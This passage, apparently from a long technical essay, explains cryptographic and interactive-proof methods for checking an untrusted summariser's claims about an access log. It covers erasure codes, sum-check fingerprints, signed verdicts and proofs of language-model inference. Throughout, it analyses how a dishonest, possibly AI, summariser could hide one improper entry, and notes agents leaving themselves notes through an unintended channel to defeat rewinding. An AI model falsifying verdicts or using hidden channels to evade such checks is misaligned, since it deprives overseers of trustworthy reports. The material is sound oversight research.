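*IntegriDB*, an older system, also needed seven hours of preparation. The newest figures, from *TruthTable* (Namboothiry, Shirzad and colleagues, 2026), are averages over the 17 of the benchmark's 22 queries that the system can prove. On some queries, Space and Time's *proof-of-sql* is faster still, producing proofs over more than a million rows in less than a second.

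Progress has been similar for databases of connections, such as who sent money to whom. *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition* (2025) found that the prover's time and memory grew in proportion to the database's size, while proof size and checking time hardly changed. *VerfGraph* (2026) reduced proving time for complex queries by a factor of roughly 34 to 60.

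Building an index first can save much of this work. In the discussion of EIP-8304, developers from a project called Willow reported that proving one search over 2,048 blocks without an index took 56 minutes on a single A100, a powerful graphics processor. Reconstructing the blocks' records took 59% of the work, and scanning the logs took 34%. They then proved that four sorted index tables merge correctly into one with 3,453,970 entries. This took 107 minutes and cost about $2, but it only has to be done once. Each later search needs only the matching entries and their neighbours. On a small test network, another developer retrieved 24,000 log entries with proofs that none were missing. The proposal didn't make it into Ethereum's next upgrade, and Felföldi is now trying to validate the index without changing the network's rules.

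The officer also has to trust the proof software. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) explains that programmers find it hard to keep the equations consistent with the computation they represent. If they leave out an equation, a false answer may satisfy all the others. zkSecurity tested three systems that can prove the output of ordinary programs and found seven bugs. Some affected correctness, and others stopped honest proofs from working. It also reproduced a known soundness bug in a fourth system. Willow used one of the three, SP1, for its merge proof. Simpler software may leave less room for such mistakes. *qedb* (Botta, Bottoni and colleagues, 2025) avoids general-purpose proofs and reports needing less than a tenth as much code as some systems that use them.

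### Who builds the index and the digest

If the summariser builds the flagged tree, it can leave one export unflagged, and every certificate made from that tree will look valid. The officer could check the flags on random entries, but the chance of finding the false one is again k/n. The summariser would falsify the flag at the entry itself, because if it dropped the flag at a higher node instead, such as the one covering 1,024 entries, a check of any of those entries would pass through that node and might expose the mistake. Sorted lists have the same weakness, because a dishonest builder can put the largest export among the smallest.

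Crosby and Wallach trust the computers that send events to the log to flag them correctly on arrival. They warn that if nobody ever audits an event, nothing guarantees that its summary is right. In the running example, the database that performs an export could flag it before the summariser sees the log.

Someone can also check an index by rebuilding it and comparing roots. In Transparency-Dev's *Verifiable Index*, an experimental design for public logs, a published function determines which search terms each entry belongs under. Anyone with enough computing power can apply it to the full log to make this check, and one trusted rebuild is enough for everyone who uses that version of the index. Alternatively, the builder can take on the work by producing a succinct proof that it followed the function.

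In DNS, whether a server can falsely deny that a name exists depends on whether it holds the signing key. A server that holds only NSEC records signed in advance can't produce a valid denial for a name that exists. *RFC 9824* (Huque, Elmerot and Gudmundsson) standardises a different method, in which the server signs each denial on demand and covers only the name queried. This makes responses smaller and stops outsiders from listing every name, but the server has to hold the signing key, so anyone who controls the server can sign a false denial.

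The digest needs the same care, because a summariser that supplies it can replace the unapproved export with a harmless entry, hash the altered log and produce valid certificates for it. In Gu and colleagues' system, the owner publishes the digest where nobody can change it, and a trusted auditor checks it against the raw database. In Crosby and Wallach's system, the computers that send events pass each new digest to auditors, who compare digests so that the log's keeper can't show different versions to different people. At least one of these auditors must be honest.

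Computing the digest takes little computation compared with reading the log. Crosby and Wallach's program could add 10,500 events a second on one processor core if other hardware produced the signatures. At that rate, 10 million entries take about 16 minutes.

### Choosing the rule

A valid certificate is of little use if the rule doesn't match the critical entry. The salesperson split the customer list into six exports of 100,000 rows, so the summariser can truthfully certify that no export exceeded 150,000 rows. The officer should choose the rule, preferably after the log is final, when the salesperson can no longer adapt to it. Succinct proofs let the officer choose almost any mechanical rule at that point, while flagged trees limit the choice to rules that use the stored summaries.

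Proofs about searches by meaning are especially easy to misinterpret. *V3DB* (2026) proves that a system correctly ran a search for the items most similar to a query. To save time, this type of search divides the items into groups and checks only the groups that seem closest. In one tested set-up, each search checked 16 of 256 groups. A relevant item in one of the other 240 would be missing from the results, but the proof would still be valid because the system followed its published procedure.

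In the running example, the officer can solve the problem by asking for every export, whatever its size, instead of only the unapproved ones. This broader rule can be applied mechanically, even if deciding whether an export was approved takes judgement. The summariser returns 212 exports from the log's 10 million entries, with a certificate that it left none out, and the officer reads them all in under two hours. If the officer judges each one correctly and can recognise a theft split across several entries, the officer will find every unapproved export in the log.

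This works because exports are rare and the database labels them reliably. A salesperson could also open customer records one at a time and photograph the screen. To catch that, the officer would need a rule that covers every view of a customer record, which might match 2 million entries. The summariser could certify that list just as well, but reading it would take the officer more than 16,000 hours.

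## Encoding the log so that a small gap becomes a large one

A digest prevents the company storing the access log from altering the entry recording the unapproved export, but not from refusing to hand it over. The company could say that a failing disk destroyed the entry, and an officer making random requests would almost certainly miss the gap. An *erasure code* spreads each entry across the stored data, so the company would have to withhold millions of stored pieces to make one entry unreadable. A related encoding makes it possible to check claims about what the log contains.

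### Erasure codes

A log with two entries, the numbers 3 and 5, can be encoded as a straight line with height 3 at position 1 and height 5 at position 2. The line has height 7 at position 3 and height 9 at position 4, and a trusted program stores these four heights as separate pieces. Two points fix a line, so any two pieces are enough to recover both entries. The storage company therefore has to withhold three of the four pieces to keep the second entry from the officer.

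Longer logs need curves instead of lines. A *polynomial* is a sum of multiples of powers of x, such as 2x² + x + 5, and its *degree* is the highest power. Just as two points fix a line, n points fix a polynomial of degree below n. The widely used *Reed-Solomon code* finds the polynomial that passes through all n entries and stores its values at, say, 2n positions. Any n of these values are enough to rebuild the log.

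For the access log, that means 20 million pieces. If the company withholds only the piece that holds the unapproved export, the officer's computer can rebuild that entry from 10 million others. To make it unrecoverable, the company has to withhold at least 10,000,001 pieces. The officer requests 20 random pieces and checks each one against a hash tree of all the pieces. If the export is unrecoverable, each request has less than a one-half chance of succeeding, so the chance that all 20 succeed is below 1/2²⁰, or less than one in a million.

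Doubling the size of a log takes a lot of extra storage. With only 10% more pieces than entries, the company would have to withhold just over 9% of the pieces, and the officer would need 145 requests for the same assurance. Neither the 9% nor the 145 depends on the length of the log.

### Storage audits

Spot checks of rented storage almost always miss a single damaged byte, but Ateniese and colleagues point out that changing one bit can ruin an encrypted file.

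Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, proposed a *proof of retrievability*, a short check that a customer could get an entire file back. In their worked example, the customer prepares the file as follows:

1. Divide the file into groups of 223 blocks and add 32 check blocks to each group. The code can then repair up to 16 damaged blocks per group.
2. Encrypt all the blocks.
3. Add *sentinels*, which are blocks of random values that look just like encrypted data.
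4. Shuffle everything into a secret order.

To check on the archive, the customer names the positions of some sentinels and asks for their values. The sentinels are unrelated to the file's content, but the archive can't tell them from the other blocks, so if it damages a share of the blocks, it damages about the same share of the sentinels. If it damages only a few blocks, the code repairs them.

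The example uses a 2-gigabyte file, which grows by about 15%, including a million sentinels. If the archive damages 0.5% of the blocks, the chance that the file becomes unrecoverable is below 1 in 200,000. A check of 1,000 sentinels has at least a 71.3% chance of detecting this damage, and the chance that 12 such checks all miss it is below one in a million. The customer can use each sentinel only once, so they last for 1,000 checks, or one a day for almost three years. Juels and Kaliski acknowledge that an archive can pass every check and still refuse to return the file.

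A single code over a very large file is slow to compute, so practical schemes encode small groups of blocks separately. The secret order matters because a server that knows the groups can destroy data by deleting a few blocks from one of them. *Robust Remote Data Checking* (Curtmola, Khan and Burns, 2008) describes a set-up in which each group has 128 data blocks and 12 check blocks, and the encoded file has 140,000 blocks. In that set-up, the server needs to delete only 13 blocks from one group, and a check of 1,137 random blocks would catch this only about 10% of the time.

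If the server doesn't know which blocks belong together, it has to delete blocks at random, and 13 deletions will almost certainly fall in different groups. Even deleting 1,400 blocks rarely destroys anything, and the same check misses a deletion that large only about once in 100,000 tries. In simulations of this set-up, attacks succeeded with probability below 0.00001 however many blocks the server deleted. Ateniese and colleagues report that, with reasonable settings, adding codes to spot checks improves the guarantee from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰.

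Shuffling a whole log would make it awkward to read. Curtmola and colleagues found that the encoder can leave the original data in order if it forms the groups from secretly chosen blocks and encrypts and shuffles the check blocks. This gives the attacker a small advantage, which slightly more redundancy or a slightly larger check can offset. They also insist that the customer do the encoding. A server that encodes its own data can protect it from accidents, but it knows the groups and can deliberately defeat the scheme. Likewise, a program the officer trusts has to encode the access log before the storage company receives it.

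### Data availability sampling

The public ledger Ethereum has used erasure codes this way since December 2025. Other systems post data to it in batches of up to 128 kilobytes, called blobs. Every computer in the network used to download every blob to check that nobody was withholding data. Now each computer downloads a few random parts of the encoded data, a method called *data availability sampling*.

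*EIP-7594* (Ryan, Feist and colleagues, 2024) specifies Ethereum's version, called PeerDAS. It encodes each blob as part of a larger table, and any half of the table's columns are enough to rebuild everything. The table has 128 columns, and an ordinary computer on the network downloads at least 8. To block recovery, an attacker has to withhold at least 65. The chance that 8 random columns are all among the remaining 63 is about 0.27%, or 1 in 370. Some computers will therefore accept data that nobody can recover, but in a network of thousands, nearly all will notice that columns are missing.

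Because each computer downloads less, the network can carry more data. Ethereum's *Fulu* specification raised the maximum from 15 blobs per block in December 2025 to 21 in January 2026. At 21 blobs, a computer with 8 columns downloads about 336 kilobytes of blob data per block, compared with 2.7 megabytes for every blob in full.

A computer's columns depend on its public ID, so an attacker could deceive a particular computer by releasing only the columns it checks. The officer can avoid this by drawing the 20 requests at random after the company has stored the log. The data also have to remain available after the first check. ethPandaOps describes a monitoring program that keeps requesting columns from Ethereum's computers to test whether they still hold the ones they are supposed to.

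### Catching a wrong encoding

If the program that encodes the log stores false pieces, every request for a piece can succeed even though the log can't be recovered. Suppose it stores 3, 5, 7 and 10 instead of 3, 5, 7 and 9. The first two pieces give the entries 3 and 5. But the line through the last two has height 1 at position 1 and height 4 at position 2, so those pieces give the entries 1 and 4. All four pieces are available and match their hash tree, but two people can rebuild different logs from them.

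PeerDAS prevents this with a *polynomial commitment*, a short value that fixes one polynomial of limited degree. Whoever made the commitment can later prove the polynomial's value at any position. Each piece of a blob comes with such a proof. A piece that doesn't lie on the committed polynomial can't have a valid proof, so a computer that samples it will reject it. Wagner and Zapico, in *A Documentation of Ethereum's PeerDAS*, prove that computers with the same commitments always rebuild the same data.

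Their proof relies on assumptions about what attackers can compute, and a large quantum computer would break the type of cryptography involved. According to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026), Ethereum developers are debating whether to postpone other work to prepare the network for quantum computers. One group wants to move the target date from 2029 to 2027.

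Without a polynomial commitment, someone has to find any inconsistency in the encoding. Any n + 1 pieces that don't lie on one polynomial of degree below n prove that the encoding is wrong. With groups of 128 data blocks, 129 pieces are enough. If a single polynomial covers the access log, the proof needs 10,000,001 pieces, which is more than the log itself. Having a trusted program do the encoding is simpler.

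### From stored data to content

The summary can be false even if the whole log is recoverable. The summariser can leave all 20 million pieces in place and still write "no unapproved exports". The officer's 20 requests will succeed, but they test only whether the company is withholding data. A piece from the extra half is a number calculated from all 10 million entries, so a person can't spot an export by looking at it.

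But if somebody replaced the export with a harmless entry and encoded the log again, all 10 million extra pieces would change. Two different polynomials of degree below n can agree at no more than n − 1 positions. The two logs already agree on n − 1 entries, so their encodings must differ everywhere else. In the two-entry example, changing the 5 to a 6 changes the pieces from 3, 5, 7, 9 to 3, 6, 9, 12.

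The officer can therefore tell the real log from a clean one by knowing the correct value of a single extra piece. The officer needs a device that reads the real log and keeps such a value, called a *fingerprint*, and a way to test the summariser's claim against it. The test is the *sum-check protocol*, which grew out of 1989 work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan on claims about formulas.

### A log with four entries

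Suppose a log has four entries, each coded as 0 for a login, 1 for viewing a record or 2 for an export. Their positions in binary are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

The officer's device picks a secret random point, here (7,3), before it reads the log. Each entry's weight is the product of two factors. The first is 7 if the first digit of the entry's position is 1, and 1 − 7 if it is 0. The second is 3 if the second digit is 1, and 1 − 3 if it is 0. The device multiplies each entry's code by its weight and keeps only the running total of the results.

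| Position | Entry | Code | Weight | Code × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | View | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| (0,1) | Login | 0 | −18 | 0 |
| (1,0) | Export | 2 | −14 | −28 |
| (1,1) | View | 1 | 21 | 21 |
| Total | | | | 5 |

This total is f(7, 3), where f(x, y) = 1 + x − y is a polynomial that equals the correct code at each of the four positions. If the export had been another view, the total would have been 19.

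The officer later asks how many exports there are. For a code v, the formula v(v − 1) gives 2 for an export and 0 for anything else. Adding up f(f − 1) over the four positions therefore gives twice the number of exports. The true total is 2, and a summariser that denies the export has to claim 0. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The summariser sends a formula in X for the total over the two positions whose first coordinate is X.
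2. The officer checks that the formula's values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total. The officer then reveals the 7 and calculates the formula's value at 7.
3. The summariser sends a second formula, for f(f − 1) with the first coordinate fixed at 7 and the second coordinate equal to X.
4. The officer checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the value from step 2, then calculates its value at 3.
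5. The device's stored value of f is 5, so the answer should be 5 × 4 = 20. The officer accepts only if it is.

The table compares an honest summariser with one that gives the answers that would be true if the export were another view.

| | Honest summariser | Liar |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 2 | 0 |
| First formula | 2X² | X² − X |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Its value at 7 | 98 | 42 |
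| Second formula | X² − 15X + 56 | 36X² + 6X |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 98 | 42 |
| Its value at 3 | 20 | 39 |
| Officer's own figure | 20 | 20 |
| Verdict | Accept | Reject |

As in the swap proof, this liar gives the answers that would be correct for a clean log. The answers agree with one another, but at the last step they don't match a number calculated from the real log.

A cleverer liar could send other formulas. The first must differ from the true formula, 2X², because its values at 0 and 1 must add up to 0. Two different formulas of degree 2 agree at no more than two of the 101 possible points, so the false formula matches the true one at the randomly chosen point with probability at most 2/101. If it doesn't match, the second formula must also be false, which gives the liar another chance of at most 2/101. The officer therefore accepts a false total with probability at most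 4/101, or about 4%.

### Ten million entries

Using a much larger prime than 101, commonly 2⁶¹ − 1 (about 2.3 billion billion), makes the error negligible. Positions in a log of 10 million entries need 24 binary digits, so the protocol takes 24 rounds. If the rule has degree 2, as above, the officer accepts a false total with probability at most (24 × 2) / (2⁶¹ − 1), or about 1 in 48 million billion.

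A rule such as "more than 150,000 rows" has a very high degree if the formula uses the row count directly. The device can avoid this by writing each row count as 24 binary digits, enough for 16.7 million rows, and keeping a separate fingerprint for each digit. The rule then has degree at most 24, and the chance of error is at most 24 × 24 divided by the prime, or about 1 in 4 million billion. The device stores 48 numbers, half of them for the secret point, and the summariser sends 25 numbers per round, or 4,800 bytes in total.

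The same exchange can verify a count that isn't zero. If it confirms that the log contains exactly 212 exports and the officer has opened 212 different export entries, the list can't be missing any. This gives the same result as a completeness certificate, but works even against a summariser with unlimited computing power, as long as the secret point doesn't leak before the officer reveals it.

The officer reveals most of the point during the exchange, so each question needs a new point. The device can prepare 1,000 points on its first pass and store about 384 kilobytes, but this takes 1,000 times as much arithmetic.

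If the officer already knows the rule, having the device count the exports as it reads the whole log is simpler and better than using fingerprints. Fingerprints are useful when the officer wants to choose the rule later, for instance after hearing that somebody split a large export into several smaller ones. The device only needs to keep fingerprints of the fields that the rule might use, not the log itself.

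### One question to the oracle

Chen, Kalai and Xi prove a more general result, in which the computation can make a huge number of queries to an oracle while the checker makes only one. Their theorem requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial that the checker can evaluate at any point. They note that any database can be put in this form, much as f turned four codes into a polynomial.

The protocol works roughly like this:

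1. The summariser runs the computation and records every question to the oracle and every answer.
2. It builds a polynomial G whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the questions, and a polynomial F whose values are the oracle's answers to them. It sends the checker a commitment to each.
3. It gives a succinct proof that the computation reaches the claimed result with these questions and answers.
4. The checker picks a random point u. The summariser reveals G(u) and F(u) and proves that both fit the commitments.
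5. The checker asks the oracle for its value at G(u) and rejects the claim if the answer isn't F(u).

If the summariser has falsified even one answer, F differs from the polynomial that the oracle would produce from G. The two polynomials have degree at most S × d, where S is the size of the computation and d is the oracle's degree, so they agree on at most S × d points. For a computation of a billion steps, an oracle of degree 24 and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance that they agree at u is about 7 in 10²⁹.

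The theorem suits "there are none" claims because it holds even if the result depends on a single answer. The number of rounds in the protocol is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Unlike the sum-check exchange with a secret fingerprint, the protocol is sound only against a summariser with limited computing power. The proof assumes that the *short integer solution* problem, a mathematical problem about grids of points, is hard to solve.

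Answering the "one question" takes the whole log, because the point G(u) will almost never be the position of an actual entry, and the oracle's value there depends on all the entries. Whoever answers has to combine all 10 million of them, as the device did with the weights, or read the answer from a trusted encoding. If the summariser supplies the value, it can give the one for a clean log. In the four-entry example, it would give 19 instead of 5, and its false total would pass.

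The officer gains little if the question is only how many large exports there were, because a trusted computer that can make a full pass over the log could count them itself. The gain is much larger for a computation that takes far longer than one pass, such as comparing every export with every other to find sets that together contain the whole customer list. The summariser does the comparisons, and the trusted computer only has to combine the entries once.

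### Why judgement doesn't fit

The polynomial methods need a mechanical rule for judging entries. The officer can read entry 7,204,118 and judge whether a manager approved the export, but that question has no sensible answer for the "entry" at (7,3), which is a weighted mixture of four real entries. Chen, Kalai and Xi describe their theorem as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, but the theorem doesn't cover human judgement in general.

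The summariser could label every entry as approved or unapproved, and a trusted program could encode the labels. The sum-check protocol would then prove that no entry is labelled unapproved. If the label on the export is false, the encoding differs almost everywhere from the encoding of the correct labels. But the officer doesn't have a fingerprint of the correct labels, and producing one would mean judging all 10 million entries.

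## Rules that need judgement, and why a single entry defeats cheap checks

A completeness certificate can give the security officer a list of all 2 million views of customer records, but it can't show whether each view had a legitimate purpose. When a salesperson opens a record to photograph the screen, the log entry looks the same as when a colleague opens it to answer the customer's call. Somebody has to compare each view with the customer's open cases and decide whether it was legitimate. If the summariser writes "no improper views", the officer can't check that claim by judging every view, because it would take 16,000 hours.

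### Judgement as an oracle

Chen, Kalai and Xi model the judge as an oracle and the task as an *oracle circuit*, a diagram of AND, OR and NOT operations plus oracle gates, each representing one question to the oracle. For "no improper views", the circuit has 2 million oracle gates, one per view, and the claim is true only if every gate returns "proper". The main quantity to keep low is the number of questions the checker itself sends to the oracle, because each one takes a person's time.

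In more complicated circuits, some questions depend on earlier answers. For example, if the judge finds a view odd, the next question may be about the e-mails the salesperson sent that afternoon.

The oracle can be a person, such as a physician who decides whether an employee is fit to work at heights, or a procedure, such as a laboratory test that measures whether a new drug is toxic (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026, *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*).

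A proof method *relativises* if its guarantees hold whatever function the oracle computes. Chen, Kalai and Xi cite the view of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute that an interactive proof has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. One reason is that nobody can write a person's judgement as a formula. Another, from Guan and colleagues, is that nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do. The well-known theorem that a prover can convince a fast verifier about a formula doesn't relativise, but the corresponding theorem about debate does.

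### One false answer

The swap proof relies on a liar who describes a slightly different log, which a trusted digest would expose. With a judgement rule, the liar can leave the log alone and change one verdict. Suppose view 1,204,118 is improper. The summariser does everything an honest one would, except that it records this view as "proper". Every entry still matches the digest and every calculation is correct, so the checker can discover the lie only by asking the judge about this view. If it asks about q of n views and never rejects an honest summariser, its chance of catching a lie in the worst position is again at most q/n.

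Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved a general result of this kind in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024). Goldwasser and Kalai explain the idea behind it in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026). One incorrect answer from an oracle can change the outcome of a computation even though every ordinary step is valid, and a verifier that queries the oracle far fewer times than the computation does may never make that query. So no proof method with such a verifier can work for every computation that uses an oracle.

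The theorem still holds if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds, or if it only needs protection from liars with limited computing power. Assuming limited computing power usually helps a great deal, and digests and succinct proofs depend on it. But it doesn't help here, because lying about the access log takes no more computing power than summarising it honestly.

"ROM" stands for the random oracle model, in which every answer is an independent random value. Chiesa and colleagues describe the computation behind the theorem as a table. Each row is a candidate drug, each column is a test, and a zero means a pass. A drug qualifies only if its row is all zeros, just as "no improper views" is true only if every verdict is "proper". Because the results are independent, 999 passes give no information about the thousandth test.

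Human verdicts are more predictable than those of an arbitrary oracle. An officer who has judged a thousand routine views by the support desk can guess the verdict on the next one. The theorem rules out only a shortcut that works for every oracle, so a particular judge and log might still allow one. But predictability gives a guarantee only if the officer knows that the improper view follows the pattern too, and it may well be the exception.

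### Claims that survive some false answers

Many claims don't depend on any single answer. A claim is *ε-robust* if it can be false only when at least a fraction ε of the answers behind it are wrong. Suppose a summary puts the share of views that had a good reason at 90% or more, and the true figure is 80%. The summariser's answers must then be wrong for at least 10% of the views, so ε is 0.1.

For robust claims, Chen, Kalai and Xi found a way round the impossibility theorem that needs only one untrusted AI:

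1. The summariser lists every question that the computation puts to the judge, with the answer, and sends the checker a digest of the list.
2. It gives a succinct proof that these answers lead to the stated conclusion.
3. The checker picks 2/ε items on the list at random, and the summariser reveals them.
4. The checker puts these questions to the judge and rejects the summary if any answer differs.

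If the conclusion is false, the chance that 2/ε random items are all correct is at most about 14%, and with 3/ε items it falls to 5%, as in any random sample. With ε at 0.1, 3/ε is 30 judgements, however long the log is. Chen, Kalai and Xi also have a version that works against liars with unlimited computing power. It needs more judgements if the questions come in layers, each depending on the answers to the previous one. Both versions assume that an honest summariser can consult the same judge or predict its verdicts exactly.

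How hard a claim is to fake depends on the log as well as the wording. If 89.9% of the views had a good reason, a claim of "at least 90%" is false, but the summariser can make it look true by falsifying just one answer in a thousand. The checker doesn't have the true figure in advance, so it has to set the smallest error it will try to catch.

### Rewinding the summariser

If the summariser runs on the company's own computers, the checker can save the summariser's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask a different question. Guan and colleagues call this *rewinding*. The summariser has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adapt its answers to what the checker has already asked. The checker can therefore treat it like a prover that wrote down all its answers beforehand, without needing a digest of them.

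This removes the need for cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider that an advantage because AI is challenging the assumptions behind it. They cite AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain problems are. If the results hold, they also allow a faster attack on a widely used type of encryption. Guan and colleagues' protocol works even against a summariser with unlimited computing power.

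Rewinding fails if the summariser can leave itself notes somewhere that the checker doesn't restore. An unintended message channel like the one the OpenAI agents found would be enough.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits from MNIST. Their oracle, a six-pixel classifier like the judge in the debate experiment, answered whether the pixels looked like a given digit. The computation queried it on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote. As the number of queries grew from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million, the number the checker had to make stayed between 74 and 80, with a typical median of 76. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. Compared with the full computation at the largest size, the checker took an eighth of the time and the prover took about 60 times as long.

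The number of questions stayed so low because the votes weren't close. In a typical image, reversing the result would have required changing about 31% of the answers, and the chance that 76 random checks all miss that many false answers is 0.69⁷⁶, or roughly one in two trillion. Guan and colleagues had chosen 50 images for which this share was at least an eighth in the smallest test. They also point out that a checker could have estimated the vote without a prover by asking about as many questions. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions. Nobody has yet shown how many realistic oversight tasks are both robust and complicated enough to need it.

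### One critical entry removes the saving

A summary that reads "no improper views" when there is one has one false answer out of 2 million. In general, one critical entry among n makes ε equal to 1/n, so 2/ε is twice the number of entries. By Guan and colleagues' theorem, the number of questions is proportional to 1/ε or to the number of oracle gates, whichever is smaller. For this claim the two are equal, so the checker has to judge essentially every entry.

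| Claim about 2 million views | What is true | Answers that must be false | Judgements for a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% had a good reason | 80% did | 10% | 30 |
| At most 1,000 were improper | 3,000 were | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| None were improper | One was | 0.00005% | 1.9 million |

Rewinding doesn't help the officer check the last claim. They can restore the summariser as often as they like and ask about each view separately, but it can stay consistent simply by answering "proper" every time.

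Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Suppose the company asks five people about every view. The computation now has 10 million answers, and the summariser has to falsify three of them to reverse the verdict on one view. The share it has to falsify has fallen from 5 in 10 million to 3 in 10 million, so the claim is less robust than before. The checker would need about 6.3 million judgements to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, compared with 1.9 million when one person judges each view. A majority vote protects against one judge's honest mistake, but the extra answers about other views don't protect this one.

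Redundancy would help only if each view affected a large share of all the answers, as an erasure code does with stored data. A laboratory can do something similar by mixing blood samples from many people and testing the mixture once. Nobody knows how to do this with judgement, so a person has to look at all 1,000 views in a batch to say whether any of them is improper.

### Signed verdicts

Goldwasser and Kalai remove the need for robustness by having the judge sign each entry together with its verdict. A *digital signature* is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. The summariser collects the signed verdicts and produces a short proof that it has a valid one for every view on the certified list, and that every verdict is "proper". It would have to forge a signature to hide the improper view.

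The proof covers claims that depend on a single verdict, and an auditor can check it years later without asking the judge anything. The summariser can extend the proof as new entries arrive, without repeating or keeping the earlier work. The guarantee assumes that *learning with errors*, a mathematical problem used in modern cryptography, is hard to solve.

However, the judge still has to judge every view, so the 16,000 hours of work the officer avoids fall to somebody else. Signatures therefore work best when a person makes the decision anyway, as when a manager approves each export. If the manager's software signs the approval, "every export has a signed approval" becomes a mechanical rule, and the summariser can prove it for all 212 exports. Record views don't normally need approval, so no such verdicts exist for them.

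Signatures also let an auditor check a claim without seeing the entries. Chiesa and colleagues prove that such a check is impossible in general with ordinary oracles, even if the verifier may do as much work as the full computation. In their example, a business partner who wants to repeat a laboratory's test of a drug has to know the drug's secret structure, but can rely on the laboratory's results if they are signed.

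The result then depends on the signer. Chiesa and colleagues assume that the signer sees the questions, signs only genuine answers and keeps the key private. If a manager signs a hundred approvals without reading them, the signatures are still valid, and a salesperson who steals the manager's key can approve their own export. The signed question should also identify the log and entry, so that nobody can reuse the verdict on one view for another that looks the same.

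### Keeping the checks hidden

Without signatures, a proof that anyone can check is hard to get, even for robust claims. Goldwasser and Kalai have a method that needs only one message from the summariser, but checking the proof requires a secret key. The summariser has to produce the proof without knowing which answers the checker will look up, and the key keeps that hidden.

They also prove a limit on what is possible without such a secret. Suppose the checker follows a fixed public procedure with no random choices, and the public settings both sides use are much shorter than the input. If checking takes far fewer questions than the computation does, no proof sent as a single message, however long, can be sound for all robust claims.

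Their counterexample is a majority vote. Take 1,000 answers, all "yes", and a fixed procedure that looks up 50 of them. Anyone can run the procedure to see which 50. If the other 950 answers were "no", the procedure would read the same 50 answers and still accept the majority as "yes", although 95% of the votes were against. The full proof has to fix the answers before anyone generates the public settings, so it prepares suitable votes for every possible version of those settings.

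The officer can avoid this problem by drawing the sample at random after the summariser has committed to its answers. But an auditor who wasn't present for the draw then has to trust that the officer drew fairly, or draw a new sample with the summariser.

### A fixed model as the judge

The company could use a fixed AI model to decide which views are improper. If the checker has the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the model is a known program, so "this model labels the view improper" is a mechanical rule, even if the labels are hard to explain. The summariser can then prove that it applied the rule to every view.

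*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves that a given language model produced a given reply to a given prompt. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, a proof covering 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and costs 6.4 cents. That is 40 to 64 times faster, per parameter and token, than zkLLM, an earlier system. The proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model without one.

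If each view and its context take about 400 tokens, ten views fit in one request, and the full list needs 200,000 requests. Proving them all would take one graphics processor seven months, or 100 processors about two days, and cost $12,800. Each proof is about 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one ordinary processor core. The checker would receive 28 terabytes of proofs and need six weeks to check them on one core. Solberg plans to shrink the proofs by proving that the checking program ran correctly, but has built only parts of this.

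These costs are small compared with 16,000 hours of human work. But a company that has both the log and the weights can skip the proof and run the model on a computer it trusts for about $300. Proofs make more sense for an outside auditor who can't see the log or the model. *Sable* doesn't yet serve that auditor well, because its proofs reveal some information about the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. Solberg reports that Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights hidden and needs only about 19 megabytes per request. Its proving time per processor is 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same prompt, according to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*.

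The auditor also has to know what the proof covers. Language models normally use arithmetic whose rounding varies with the hardware, so the proof in *Sable* covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On a standard test text, this version's most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad exam for AI models, compared with 83.2% for the original. A company that chose the original because it was good at spotting improper views would have to test the whole-number version as well. The proof must also tie each prompt to the log's digest, or the summariser could run the right model on a doctored entry.

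### Cheaper proofs that check only a sample

Researchers have sped up these proofs by checking only part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the prover commit to all the model's intermediate values and then reveal a few random paths through them. For the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, they measured 388.3 seconds for a full zkLLM proof and 5.8 milliseconds for committing to the values. They acknowledge that they give up some soundness for this speed. Their method suits cases where repeated questions give many chances to catch cheating, or where the prover fears a penalty.

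In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove only some of the requests, which slows the service by only about 1%. They want to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model than customers pay for. If a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests, as they assume, 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of exposing it, even if a check recognises only 1% of the bad replies. But if a summariser falsifies one reply out of 200,000, 3,000 checks have only a 1.5% chance of catching it, even if the officer recognises every false reply.

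*FlashProve-Next* samples within each reply and allows some cheating by design. At Song's default settings, the prover can replace just under half of the words in every reply and still pass. If one reply labels ten views, the summariser can safely change one label. A stricter threshold of 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, which makes proving about 6.6 times as much work. Song excludes small changes to the output by a provider that has already run the full computation. That exclusion is reasonable for a customer worried about paying too much, but a summariser would hide a critical entry by changing just one label.

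Special hardware can certify the model's run with much less overhead. Guo and colleagues cite about 20% on one common type of graphics processor. The officer then has to trust the chip maker's keys and software, as Song points out, and trust that nobody can extract secrets from the chip while it runs.

### What the model misses

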